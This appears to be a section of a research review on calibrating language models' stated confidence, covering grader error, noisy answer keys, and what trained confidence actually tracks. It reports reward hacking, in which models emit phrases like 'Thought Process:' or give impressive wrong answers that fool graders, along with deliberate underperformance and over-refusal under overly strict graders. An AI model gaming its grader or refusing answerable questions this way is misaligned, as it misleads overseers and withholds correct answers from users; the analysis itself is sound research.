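Some developers penalise hedging without checking whether the hedged claims are true. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to caption images and reduces the reward when a caption contains more uncertain phrases than a quota that grows with the caption's length. This limits blanket hedging, but a caption of a blurred photograph may need more hedges than the quota allows. A proper score on each claim would penalise only misplaced hedges.

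## Grader error and label noise

Almost every reward described so far relies on a grader to decide which answers are correct, and graders make mistakes. A strictly proper score therefore teaches the model to state the chance that the grader will mark its answer correct, which can be well above or below the chance that the answer is correct.

### What a proper score teaches when the grader errs

Suppose the grader passes a share $f$ of wrong answers and fails a share $n$ of right ones. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then passes with probability

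$$m = p(1-n) + (1-p)f = f + (1-f-n)\,p.$$

The Brier score is strictly proper and compares the stated confidence with the grader's verdict, so the best confidence to state is $m$. The theory behind these rewards already implies this. Fan and colleagues note that the Brier score's optimum is the expected verdict, and Damani and colleagues' theorem is about the chance that an answer agrees with the reference.

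If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the best reports are:

| True chance of being right | 0% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best stated confidence | 20% | 55% | 67% | 90% |

The grading errors pull the model's stated confidence toward $f/(f+n)$, or 67%, where the two kinds of error cancel out. A model that gets two thirds of its answers right would therefore state the right confidence on average, but it would be overconfident in the answers least likely to be right and underconfident in those most likely to be right.

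If the developer knows $f$ and $n$, a program can undo the squeeze:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{1-f-n}.$$

A stated 55% becomes 0.35/0.7, or 50%. The developer can also correct the training target by replacing a verdict $v$ of 1 or 0 with $(v-f)/(1-f-n)$. In the example, a pass then counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29. These targets average 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones, so stating the true chance again gives the best expected Brier score. The corrected targets become noisier as $f+n$ approaches 1, the point at which the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

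Estimating $f$ and $n$ requires a sample of answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct accuracy estimates from a model judge.

The correction assumes that the grader is equally likely to err on every answer. Suppose the grader never errs on numbers but marks 40% of correct names wrong, and half the questions ask for each. A model that is right 90% of the time on both, and can tell them apart, will learn to state 90% for numbers and 54% for names. Correcting both with the average failure rate of 20% gives 113% and 68%, when both should be 90%.

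Real graders' error rates can vary at least this much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader error, cites a grader that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows error rates to differ between groups of outputs, which helps if the developer knows which groups to separate.

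### When pleasing the grader pays

If the grader's errors are unrelated to the answer, and its two error rates, $f$ and $n$, sum to less than 1, the answer most likely to be right is also the most likely to pass. The noise then distorts the model's confidence but doesn't reward it for changing its answer. If some wrong answers pass more easily than others, changing the answer can raise the reward.

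Suppose a grader never fails a right answer, and the model can choose between a plain answer and a more impressive one:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Chance of passing if wrong | Chance of passing | Best average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Impressive | 30% | 50% | 65% | 0.42 |

The model does best by giving the impressive answer and stating 65% confidence, because the grader will pass 65% of such answers. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the grader, although only 30% of the answers are right. This differs from confidence reward hacking, where the model fails on purpose and states low confidence. The model would also do best by giving the impressive answer under a plain correctness reward.

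A grader that is too strict gives the model an incentive to refuse. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, answering beats refusing only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of passing. If the grader fails 42% of right answers and passes no wrong ones, the answer must have about an 86% chance of being right to reach that threshold. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%, but even an answer that is certain to be right passes only 58% of the time, so the best policy is to refuse every question. An overly strict grader would be consistent with the near-total refusal in Wei and colleagues' run with a rule-based grader.

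### Where graders go wrong

Answer keys contain errors and gaps. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. In mathematics, a key may give only one valid answer to a problem that has several.

Exact string matching, which Damani and colleagues used to train RLCR on HotpotQA, can mark a large share of right answers wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge two models' answers to questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets. Exact matching had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. It probably rejected a smaller share of the RLCR model's right answers, because training also rewards matching the answer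 key's wording. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme adaptation, in which a model switched to Chinese because its grader rejected answers in English.

A grading program has to find the final answer in a response and put it in a standard form before comparing it with the key. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures.

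Model judges can recognise more of the right answers, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports an increase from 84% to 92% on one mathematics dataset. But they also pass more wrong answers, and style can sway them, as when judges give credit for hedged text. Some judges have passed a response consisting of a single colon. Llama-3-70B passed wrong responses that used meaningless symbols or stock openings 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 passed them 6% of the time.

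The table combines three measured pairs of error rates with the formula above. The mathematics figures come from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Best report at a true 0% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, factual questions | 0% | 42% | 0% | 29% | 58% |
| Rule-based grader, MATH-500 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 45% | 90% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 34% | 16% | 34% | 59% | 84% |

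Strict matching thus pushes confidence down everywhere, while this judge would teach a model to state 34% for answers that are certainly wrong.

### Accuracy can survive noise that distorts confidence

Most experiments on grader error measure accuracy, not calibration. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens to accuracy when the errors are random. A right answer earns $1-n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$, so the gap between them is

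$$J = 1-f-n,$$

the same factor that squeezes the confidence scale. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share $b$ of wrong responses to a question changes over training time $t$ at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong responses eventually disappear, however noisy the grader. If $J$ is negative, they take over. Noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, unless the grader is worse than random.

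They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial grading errors. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs are finite, so slower learning can still lower final accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean grading. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were correct programs marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were incorrect programs marked right.

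Longer training would not correct miscalibration caused by grader error. If a grader fails 10% of right answers, a model that has learned to answer every question correctly still earns the most reward by stating 90% confidence.

The difference can be much larger. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards. If the model's confidence had been trained with a proper score on the same rewards, and the model could not tell which rewards were flipped, its best report would have been $0.4 + 0.2p$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer was correct. Its stated confidence would have ranged only from 40% for answers certain to be wrong to 60% for answers certain to be right.

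Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Rahman and colleagues corrupted the answer keys for up to 90% of their training questions. Llama did worse on new mathematics problems once half the keys were wrong, but its training reward was about the same at every level of corruption. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the model was memorising the wrong answers, in which case a developer would not be able to detect the problem from the training reward.

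### Wrong keys that match the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key harms training differently from a randomly flipped reward, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Earlier work had reported that models trained entirely on wrong keys did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind that result, which used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as keys, and found that many of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the keys with those lists using a program and a judge model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

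They then trained the same model on these keys with GRPO. Its accuracy was lower than with correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition problems and 8.5 on the AMC ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With random numbers as keys, it scored below the untrained model. Real errors also lowered accuracy. Training on the uncorrected BIRD examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

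Zhu and Kang also tried several algorithms designed to handle noise, including one that corrects the rewards for known error rates. With half the keys wrong, none clearly beat ordinary GRPO, and all were more than three points below clean training on MATH-500. The corrections assume that errors are independent of the question, which was not true here.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer key active if the model sometimes produces that answer and inactive if it never does. An active key reinforces a mistake, while an inactive key gives every response a reward of 0, so GRPO makes no update. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong keys, then measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and three on other subjects.

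| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

The untrained model scored 24.8% on mathematics and 27.7% on other subjects, so training with 90% active keys was worse than no training. With 50% wrong keys, the two kinds did about equal harm in mathematics, but active keys did clearly more harm in other subjects.

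Inactive keys do more harm when the reward depends on confidence. They make every answer count as wrong, so RLCR pushes the model toward low confidence and an abstention reward pushes it toward refusal. Active keys would instead train the model to be confident in its own typical mistakes, as a majority vote does when the majority is wrong.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues replace a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent and has remained the most common over several passes through the data. With half the keys wrong, this raised mathematics accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% for active keys and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. In the active case, more than 90% of the replacement keys were right, and the rest were mistakes that the model kept repeating.

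### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Some studies of noisy rewards find that an imperfect grader is good enough, while others find that noise is destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are consistent when different kinds of error are considered separately. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong answer keys lower accuracy gradually as their number grows. The worst damage occurs when the grader accepts wrong answers because of some feature the model can learn to produce.

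They cite a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems. When the grader passed any response containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean grading. When it passed any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a feature that worked only half the time, probably because honest attempts passed more often. The impressive answer in the earlier example also passes only half the time when wrong, but the honest alternative there passes just 60% of the time. The incentive to please the grader should therefore be strongest on hard questions, where honest attempts often fail.

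The same thing has happened with ordinary judge models. In one run, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. If the run had also trained the model's confidence with a proper scoring rule, the model would have scored best by reporting confidence close to 100%, which would have matched the judge's verdicts.

Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

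### Noise in confidence training itself

Hardly anyone has trained a language model to state its confidence while varying the grader's errors. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that grading errors may affect confidence estimates, but they don't test this. The closest experiments use other ways of fitting confidence.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes training a model that chooses among fixed options, with some of the labels deliberately corrupted:

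| Wrong labels | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None added | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10%, random | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20%, random | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40%, random | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20%, between easily confused options | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

The noise lowered confidence faster than accuracy, as expected of a model that predicts the corrupted label. With 10% of the labels wrong, the model went from overconfident to underconfident while its ECE slightly improved, so a developer watching only ECE would have missed the change. The experiment had only one run per noise level. The corrupted labels were also used in a later step that rescales the confidence, so we can't separate the effect of noise on training from its effect on rescaling.

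Feng and colleagues studied formulas that convert a model's stated confidence into a better calibrated number. They fitted and selected the formulas using exact-match verdicts, then tested them on 141 new answers. The selected formulas had a Brier score 0.239 better than the raw confidence when exact match graded the answers, but 0.103 worse when humans graded the same answers. A system that withholds answers below 80% confidence would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100 questions, and only 8 more wrong ones, if it had used the formulas instead of the raw confidence. On a fresh set of questions, the selected formula was worse by only 0.017, which could be chance, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

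Even a little grading noise can make a system abstain more often if it sets its abstention threshold from graded examples. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Randomly flipping 1% of the verdicts reduced coverage by about 2 points, and flipping 5% made the system abstain on nearly half of the questions. The paper presents this as a safety feature because the system errs by abstaining. But the extra abstentions come from noise in the labels, and users lose correct answers that the model would otherwise have given.

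### Errors in measuring calibration

A faulty grader in the final test can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that string matching had marked wrong. They found that four of one model's answers and three of the other's were correct, and they dropped one disputed question. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for the first model and from 88% to 92% for the second. Before the check, a model that stated 91% confidence and was right 91% of the time would have looked five points overconfident. The problem was worse for biographies, where a judge model labelled 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia and hand-checking overturned 15 of those labels.

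A lenient grader can hide overconfidence. If a model states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but the grader passes half of the model's wrong answers, the measured accuracy will be 80% and the ECE will be zero. Using the same grader for training and testing makes this more likely, because the model has learned to match that grader's verdicts.

Grading errors also bias comparisons between methods. Let methods $a$ and $b$ state confidences $q_a$ and $q_b$ for the same answer, and let the grader's verdict be $v$ when the truth is $c$. Feng and colleagues show that the grading error changes the difference between their Brier scores by

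$$-2\,(q_a-q_b)(v-c).$$

In one case, the raw confidence was 100%, a fitted formula gave 72%, and exact matching marked a correct answer wrong. The formula's Brier score was 0.08 worse than the raw confidence's when the answer was graded as correct, but 0.48 better under exact matching. A grading error affects the comparison only when the two methods give different confidences, and marking a correct answer wrong always favours the method with the lower confidence.

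Confidence training usually lowers confidence, so overly strict grading can exaggerate its benefit. On HotpotQA, graded by string matching, the correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.37 and the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03. If string matching had marked enough correct answers wrong to understate both models' accuracy by ten points, their true ECEs would be about 0.27 and 0.10. RLCR would still be better calibrated, but its advantage would be half as large.

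AUROC has a similar weakness. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that if a confidence measure and a grader share a bias, the measure will look better or worse than it is, however large the test. For example, if both favour short answers, the grader will mark some correct long answers wrong, and the measure's low confidence in them will count as correctly predicting errors.

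Using several judges helps check for grader error. Wei and colleagues rescored their abstaining model with three judge models and found error rates between 18% and 20%, with the same advantage over other methods each time. But judges can share mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that a single judge's verdicts can also change with its prompt.

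A stronger judge doesn't fix incomplete reference answers. Feng and colleagues collected 26 factually correct answers that a dataset's reference labels marked as wrong. Judges given only the reference answers scored them about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. Feng and colleagues' own grader accepts an answer that matches the reference. Otherwise, it checks the answer against evidence retrieved using only the question, so the answer can't influence which evidence is retrieved. On new answers, its error rate, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight other graders.

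A developer can check existing labels with less work. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends relabelling a sample independently, dropping the examples where the labels disagree, and seeing whether the calibration results change. For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the errors can change as the model does. One grader without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

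## What trained confidence tracks

Even with a perfect grader, a good calibration score doesn't show what a model bases its stated confidence on. One model might have learned that it gets 40% of medical questions right, and state 40% on all of them. Another might state high confidence whenever it would give the same answer if asked again. Both could have the same ECE on familiar questions, but the first could be miscalibrated on subjects missing from its training data, and the second could be overconfident in mistakes it makes every time.

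### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for the information behind trained confidence in ten small open-weight models. The models answered multiple-choice questions directly, without reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option instead of sampling answers. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is

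$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the option probabilities and $M$ is the number of options.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Consistency | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 97% | 1% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.08 | 40% | 30% |
| 25% each | 0 | 25% | 25% |

Yax and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a linear probe on its last layer, to predict how accurately the original model would answer a question. The fine-tuned copy can no longer answer questions, so training couldn't reward it for failing on purpose. They held out whole topics for testing. In medicine, for example, they trained on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

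Before training, the confidence the models stated in text had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the predictions of a probe on the models' activations had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the rise may come from the switch to a probe, and fitting a probe to the models before training would have shown how much.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

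On the held-out medical topics, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were about right where the model reliably chose the correct option, and far too high where it reliably chose the same wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's real accuracy was often lower. A prediction below 25% would require evidence against the option the model prefers.

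Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, and it was low even on problems that the model reliably got wrong. The held-out questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with single digits, so the test was much closer to the training questions than in medicine.

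Yax and colleagues conclude that whether the predictions track accuracy or consistency depends on how close a question is to the training questions. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency and the further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

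The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and stayed high. In science and medicine, the predictions later came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never did on the held-out topics. By then the models had largely memorised how well they did on particular questions. A developer who tested on questions similar to the training ones would wrongly conclude that the model could detect its own reliable errors.

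Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to introspection, and accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer many questions. For arithmetic, another possibility is that the fine-tuned copy, which was trained on about 100,000 sums, became better at them than the original and could detect when the original would choose a wrong option.

The last layer also determines the option probabilities, so a probe there might read consistency off the model's output. To check this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The medical predictions still followed consistency more closely than accuracy (0.88 against 0.76), so the signal is present well before the output. The arithmetic predictions no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

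A model whose stated confidence tracks the consistency of its answers can still be well calibrated. If 85% of its highly consistent answers are right, it can learn to state 85% on all of them. That number is calibrated, matches the model's own estimate and gives the reader a fair impression. But on a subject where only half of the consistent answers are right, the model will probably still state about 85%. RLCR's mix of overconfidence and underconfidence on unfamiliar datasets would fit this pattern, though nobody ran this analysis on the RLCR models.

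### Standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied eight models with no special confidence training, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Its results therefore describe how models report confidence before such training.

The experiment has two stages. In the first, a model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence in that answer. In the second, it sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Nothing in the first stage mentions this later decision.

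Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. When the predictor was the probability of the answer's tokens instead, the difference was close to zero. The standard prompt included a call for caution and a warning that some questions had no right option, but the pattern was the same with a neutral prompt.

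A difference like this can appear even when nothing is wrong with the stated confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance, and the model states exactly those numbers. If it then withholds every answer it marked 50%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.74, which is 0.26 lower, because chance determines which answers turn out right.

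Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). The reverse test removed the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could account for, and the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

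Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the part unrelated to correctness would not predict what the model does next. That is true only if the noise is gone by the time the model decides. If the model overrates an answer and the mistake persists, it will state high confidence and then stand by the answer, so that part would still predict its behavior. The analysis shows that a lasting part of stated confidence has little to do with correctness, but not whether that part is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate.

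A model that is overconfident in an answer, states that confidence and acts on it is honestly reporting its own estimate, even though the estimate is badly calibrated and leads readers to trust the answer too much.

Gemma 4's activations show a similar pattern. Kumaran recorded them just after the model answered, before it had seen the second prompt. A probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations.

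Kumaran then tested whether such a direction affects the model's decision to answer or abstain, using the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, minus the part shared with the same difference for token probabilities. Shifting the activations along this direction toward low confidence while the model was deciding made it abstain more often. Shifting them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. This links the internal state behind stated confidence to the decision, but the test covers one model and 200 questions. The matching direction for token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence isn't the only influence.

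### A signal the model already has

If a model contains information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out, training may only need to teach the model to express it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that training works this way. They trained Llama-3-8B on factual questions with GRPO and the same reward as RLCR.

After training, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, and the Brier score fell from 0.50 to 0.17. Stating 36% confidence on every answer would have scored 0.23, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The 0.38 looks too low, because the untrained model's average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 34.5%, which implies an ECE of at least 0.52.

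Applying the model's output layer to its earlier layers shows what confidence it would state if it stopped there. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended at high confidence. After training, the late layers moved many of the wrong answers to low confidence. Training left the geometry of the model's internal representations at the point where it states its confidence almost unchanged in every layer, so it seems to have changed how the model uses existing information more than it built anything new.

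By contrast, a second kind of training taught the model to write the marker "uncertain" during its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57%. After training, the model used it on 76% of its wrong answers, up from 39%, but also on about 36% of its right ones, up from 8%. The weights changed by about as much as in the confidence training, but this time the late layers' representations changed visibly.

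The evidence for an existing signal is fairly good, but it doesn't show what that signal is. The geometry could stay just as intact if training taught the model to base its confidence on how consistent its answer was, or on how obscure the question looked. Guo and colleagues also caution that their analyses don't prove that the stated number is the true chance of being right.

Their results by dataset show how far it can be from that. The last column follows from the others.

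| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | When wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68% | 55% | 33% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 58% | 43% | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 53% | 29% | 38% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 70% | 34% | 44% |
| MuSiQue | 14% | 39% | 21% | 23% |

In every dataset, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which helps a reader compare two answers from the same dataset. But it was less confident on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, even though its accuracy was 20 points higher on TriviaQA. A reader who took its 48% confidence on TriviaQA at face value would trust it too little.

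### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, make consistency the explicit target. They call stated confidence faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, which they estimate from how much its sampled answers agree. Of these rewards, this one comes closest to training a model to report its own estimate, provided that agreement is a fair measure of what the model believes.

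The model writes a confidence after each sentence. A sentence counts as faithful if that number is within 0.1 of the sampled agreement. The model also predicts, in a separate prompt, what share of its sentences are faithful. The accuracy of that prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted share} - \text{actual share})^2.$$

If a response is more faithful than the group average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$, where $Z$ is 1 for a perfect prediction. A model that predicts 90% when the actual share is 50% has a $Z$ of 0.84, so its multiplier is 1.84 instead of 2. The full reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration.

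The models were trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets. In the table, a faithfulness score of 1 is perfect, and the Brier score compares the agreement among sampled answers with their correctness.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards, no multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
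| | With multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards, no multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With multiplier | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The multiplier made the largest difference to how well Qwen's training transferred. Without it, faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA but fell on most of the other datasets. With it, faithfulness was above 0.8 on all ten. (The new datasets weren't entirely new, because an earlier supervised stage had used 200 examples from each to teach the output format.)

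It is less clear that self-judgment caused the gain. Even a poor prediction usually gives a multiplier well above 1, so the method also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards. The comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of this extra weight from that of self-judgment, but a run with the multiplier fixed at about 1.9 would. Liu and colleagues do find that the models' predictions of their own faithfulness improved during training, but note that this is only one narrow kind of self-knowledge.

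A faithful confidence number may not help a reader who wants to know whether an answer is right. As a predictor of correctness, Llama's sampled agreement had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 that writing 41% beside every answer would score. When a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, the faithful confidence is close to 100%, which misleads the reader.

Faithfulness can also rise while the answers get worse. In the main runs, Liu and colleagues chose training questions using the model's own judgments of how faithful it was. When they chose the questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% before training to 23%. The correctness reward was evidently too weak to prevent this, and the faithfulness reward doesn't favor right answers, since a wrong answer can match its stated confidence just as well.

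### Topic, difficulty and familiarity

A model might also learn to state confidence from features of the question, without using any information about its own answer. In the simplest case, it would learn how often it gets each topic right. Yax and colleagues found that stated confidence tracked consistency on ophthalmology questions. The training set didn't include ophthalmology, so a memorised score for that topic can't explain the result. Guo and colleagues' model stated higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones within each dataset, so a single learned confidence per dataset can't explain its results either.

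Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. An obscure name in a question may make a model's answers vary and also lead it to state low confidence, even if the model never uses that variation to judge its confidence. Yax and colleagues chose held-out topics on which the models' average accuracy was within about one to four points of their accuracy on the training topics, so the test topics weren't simply harder, but individual questions can still look hard. The models predicted their accuracy before answering, when such cues would have been useful.

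Kumaran controlled for difficulty directly on one dataset, measuring it by how often GPT-4o got each question right in 20 attempts. When difficulty was added to controls for correctness and token probabilities, it barely weakened the link between stated confidence and the later decision. The questions that are hard for GPT-4o may differ from those that are hard for the other models.

Guo and colleagues report that, after training, the correlation between stated confidence and the model's success rate over repeated attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The model could achieve this just by judging how hard each question is, because the success rate is a property of the question, not of any one answer. Confidence also varied about half as much between attempts at the same question as it had before training, which we would expect if the model had learned to rate questions.

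The distance analysis shows that one kind of familiarity, closeness to the confidence-training questions, clearly matters. A model may also be more confident and consistent about people and places that appeared often in its original training text, but none of these studies measures that. Kumaran's closest check probed Gemma 4 at the end of the question, before the model had read the answer options. The AUROC for the later decision was 0.68 at that point, compared with 0.94 after the answer, so the wording of the question accounts for only part of the signal. Some of the increase may come from reading the options rather than from choosing one.

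A stricter test would compare the model's stated confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. Topic, wording, difficulty and familiarity would be the same for both, so a model that states higher confidence in its right answers must be using something about the answer itself.
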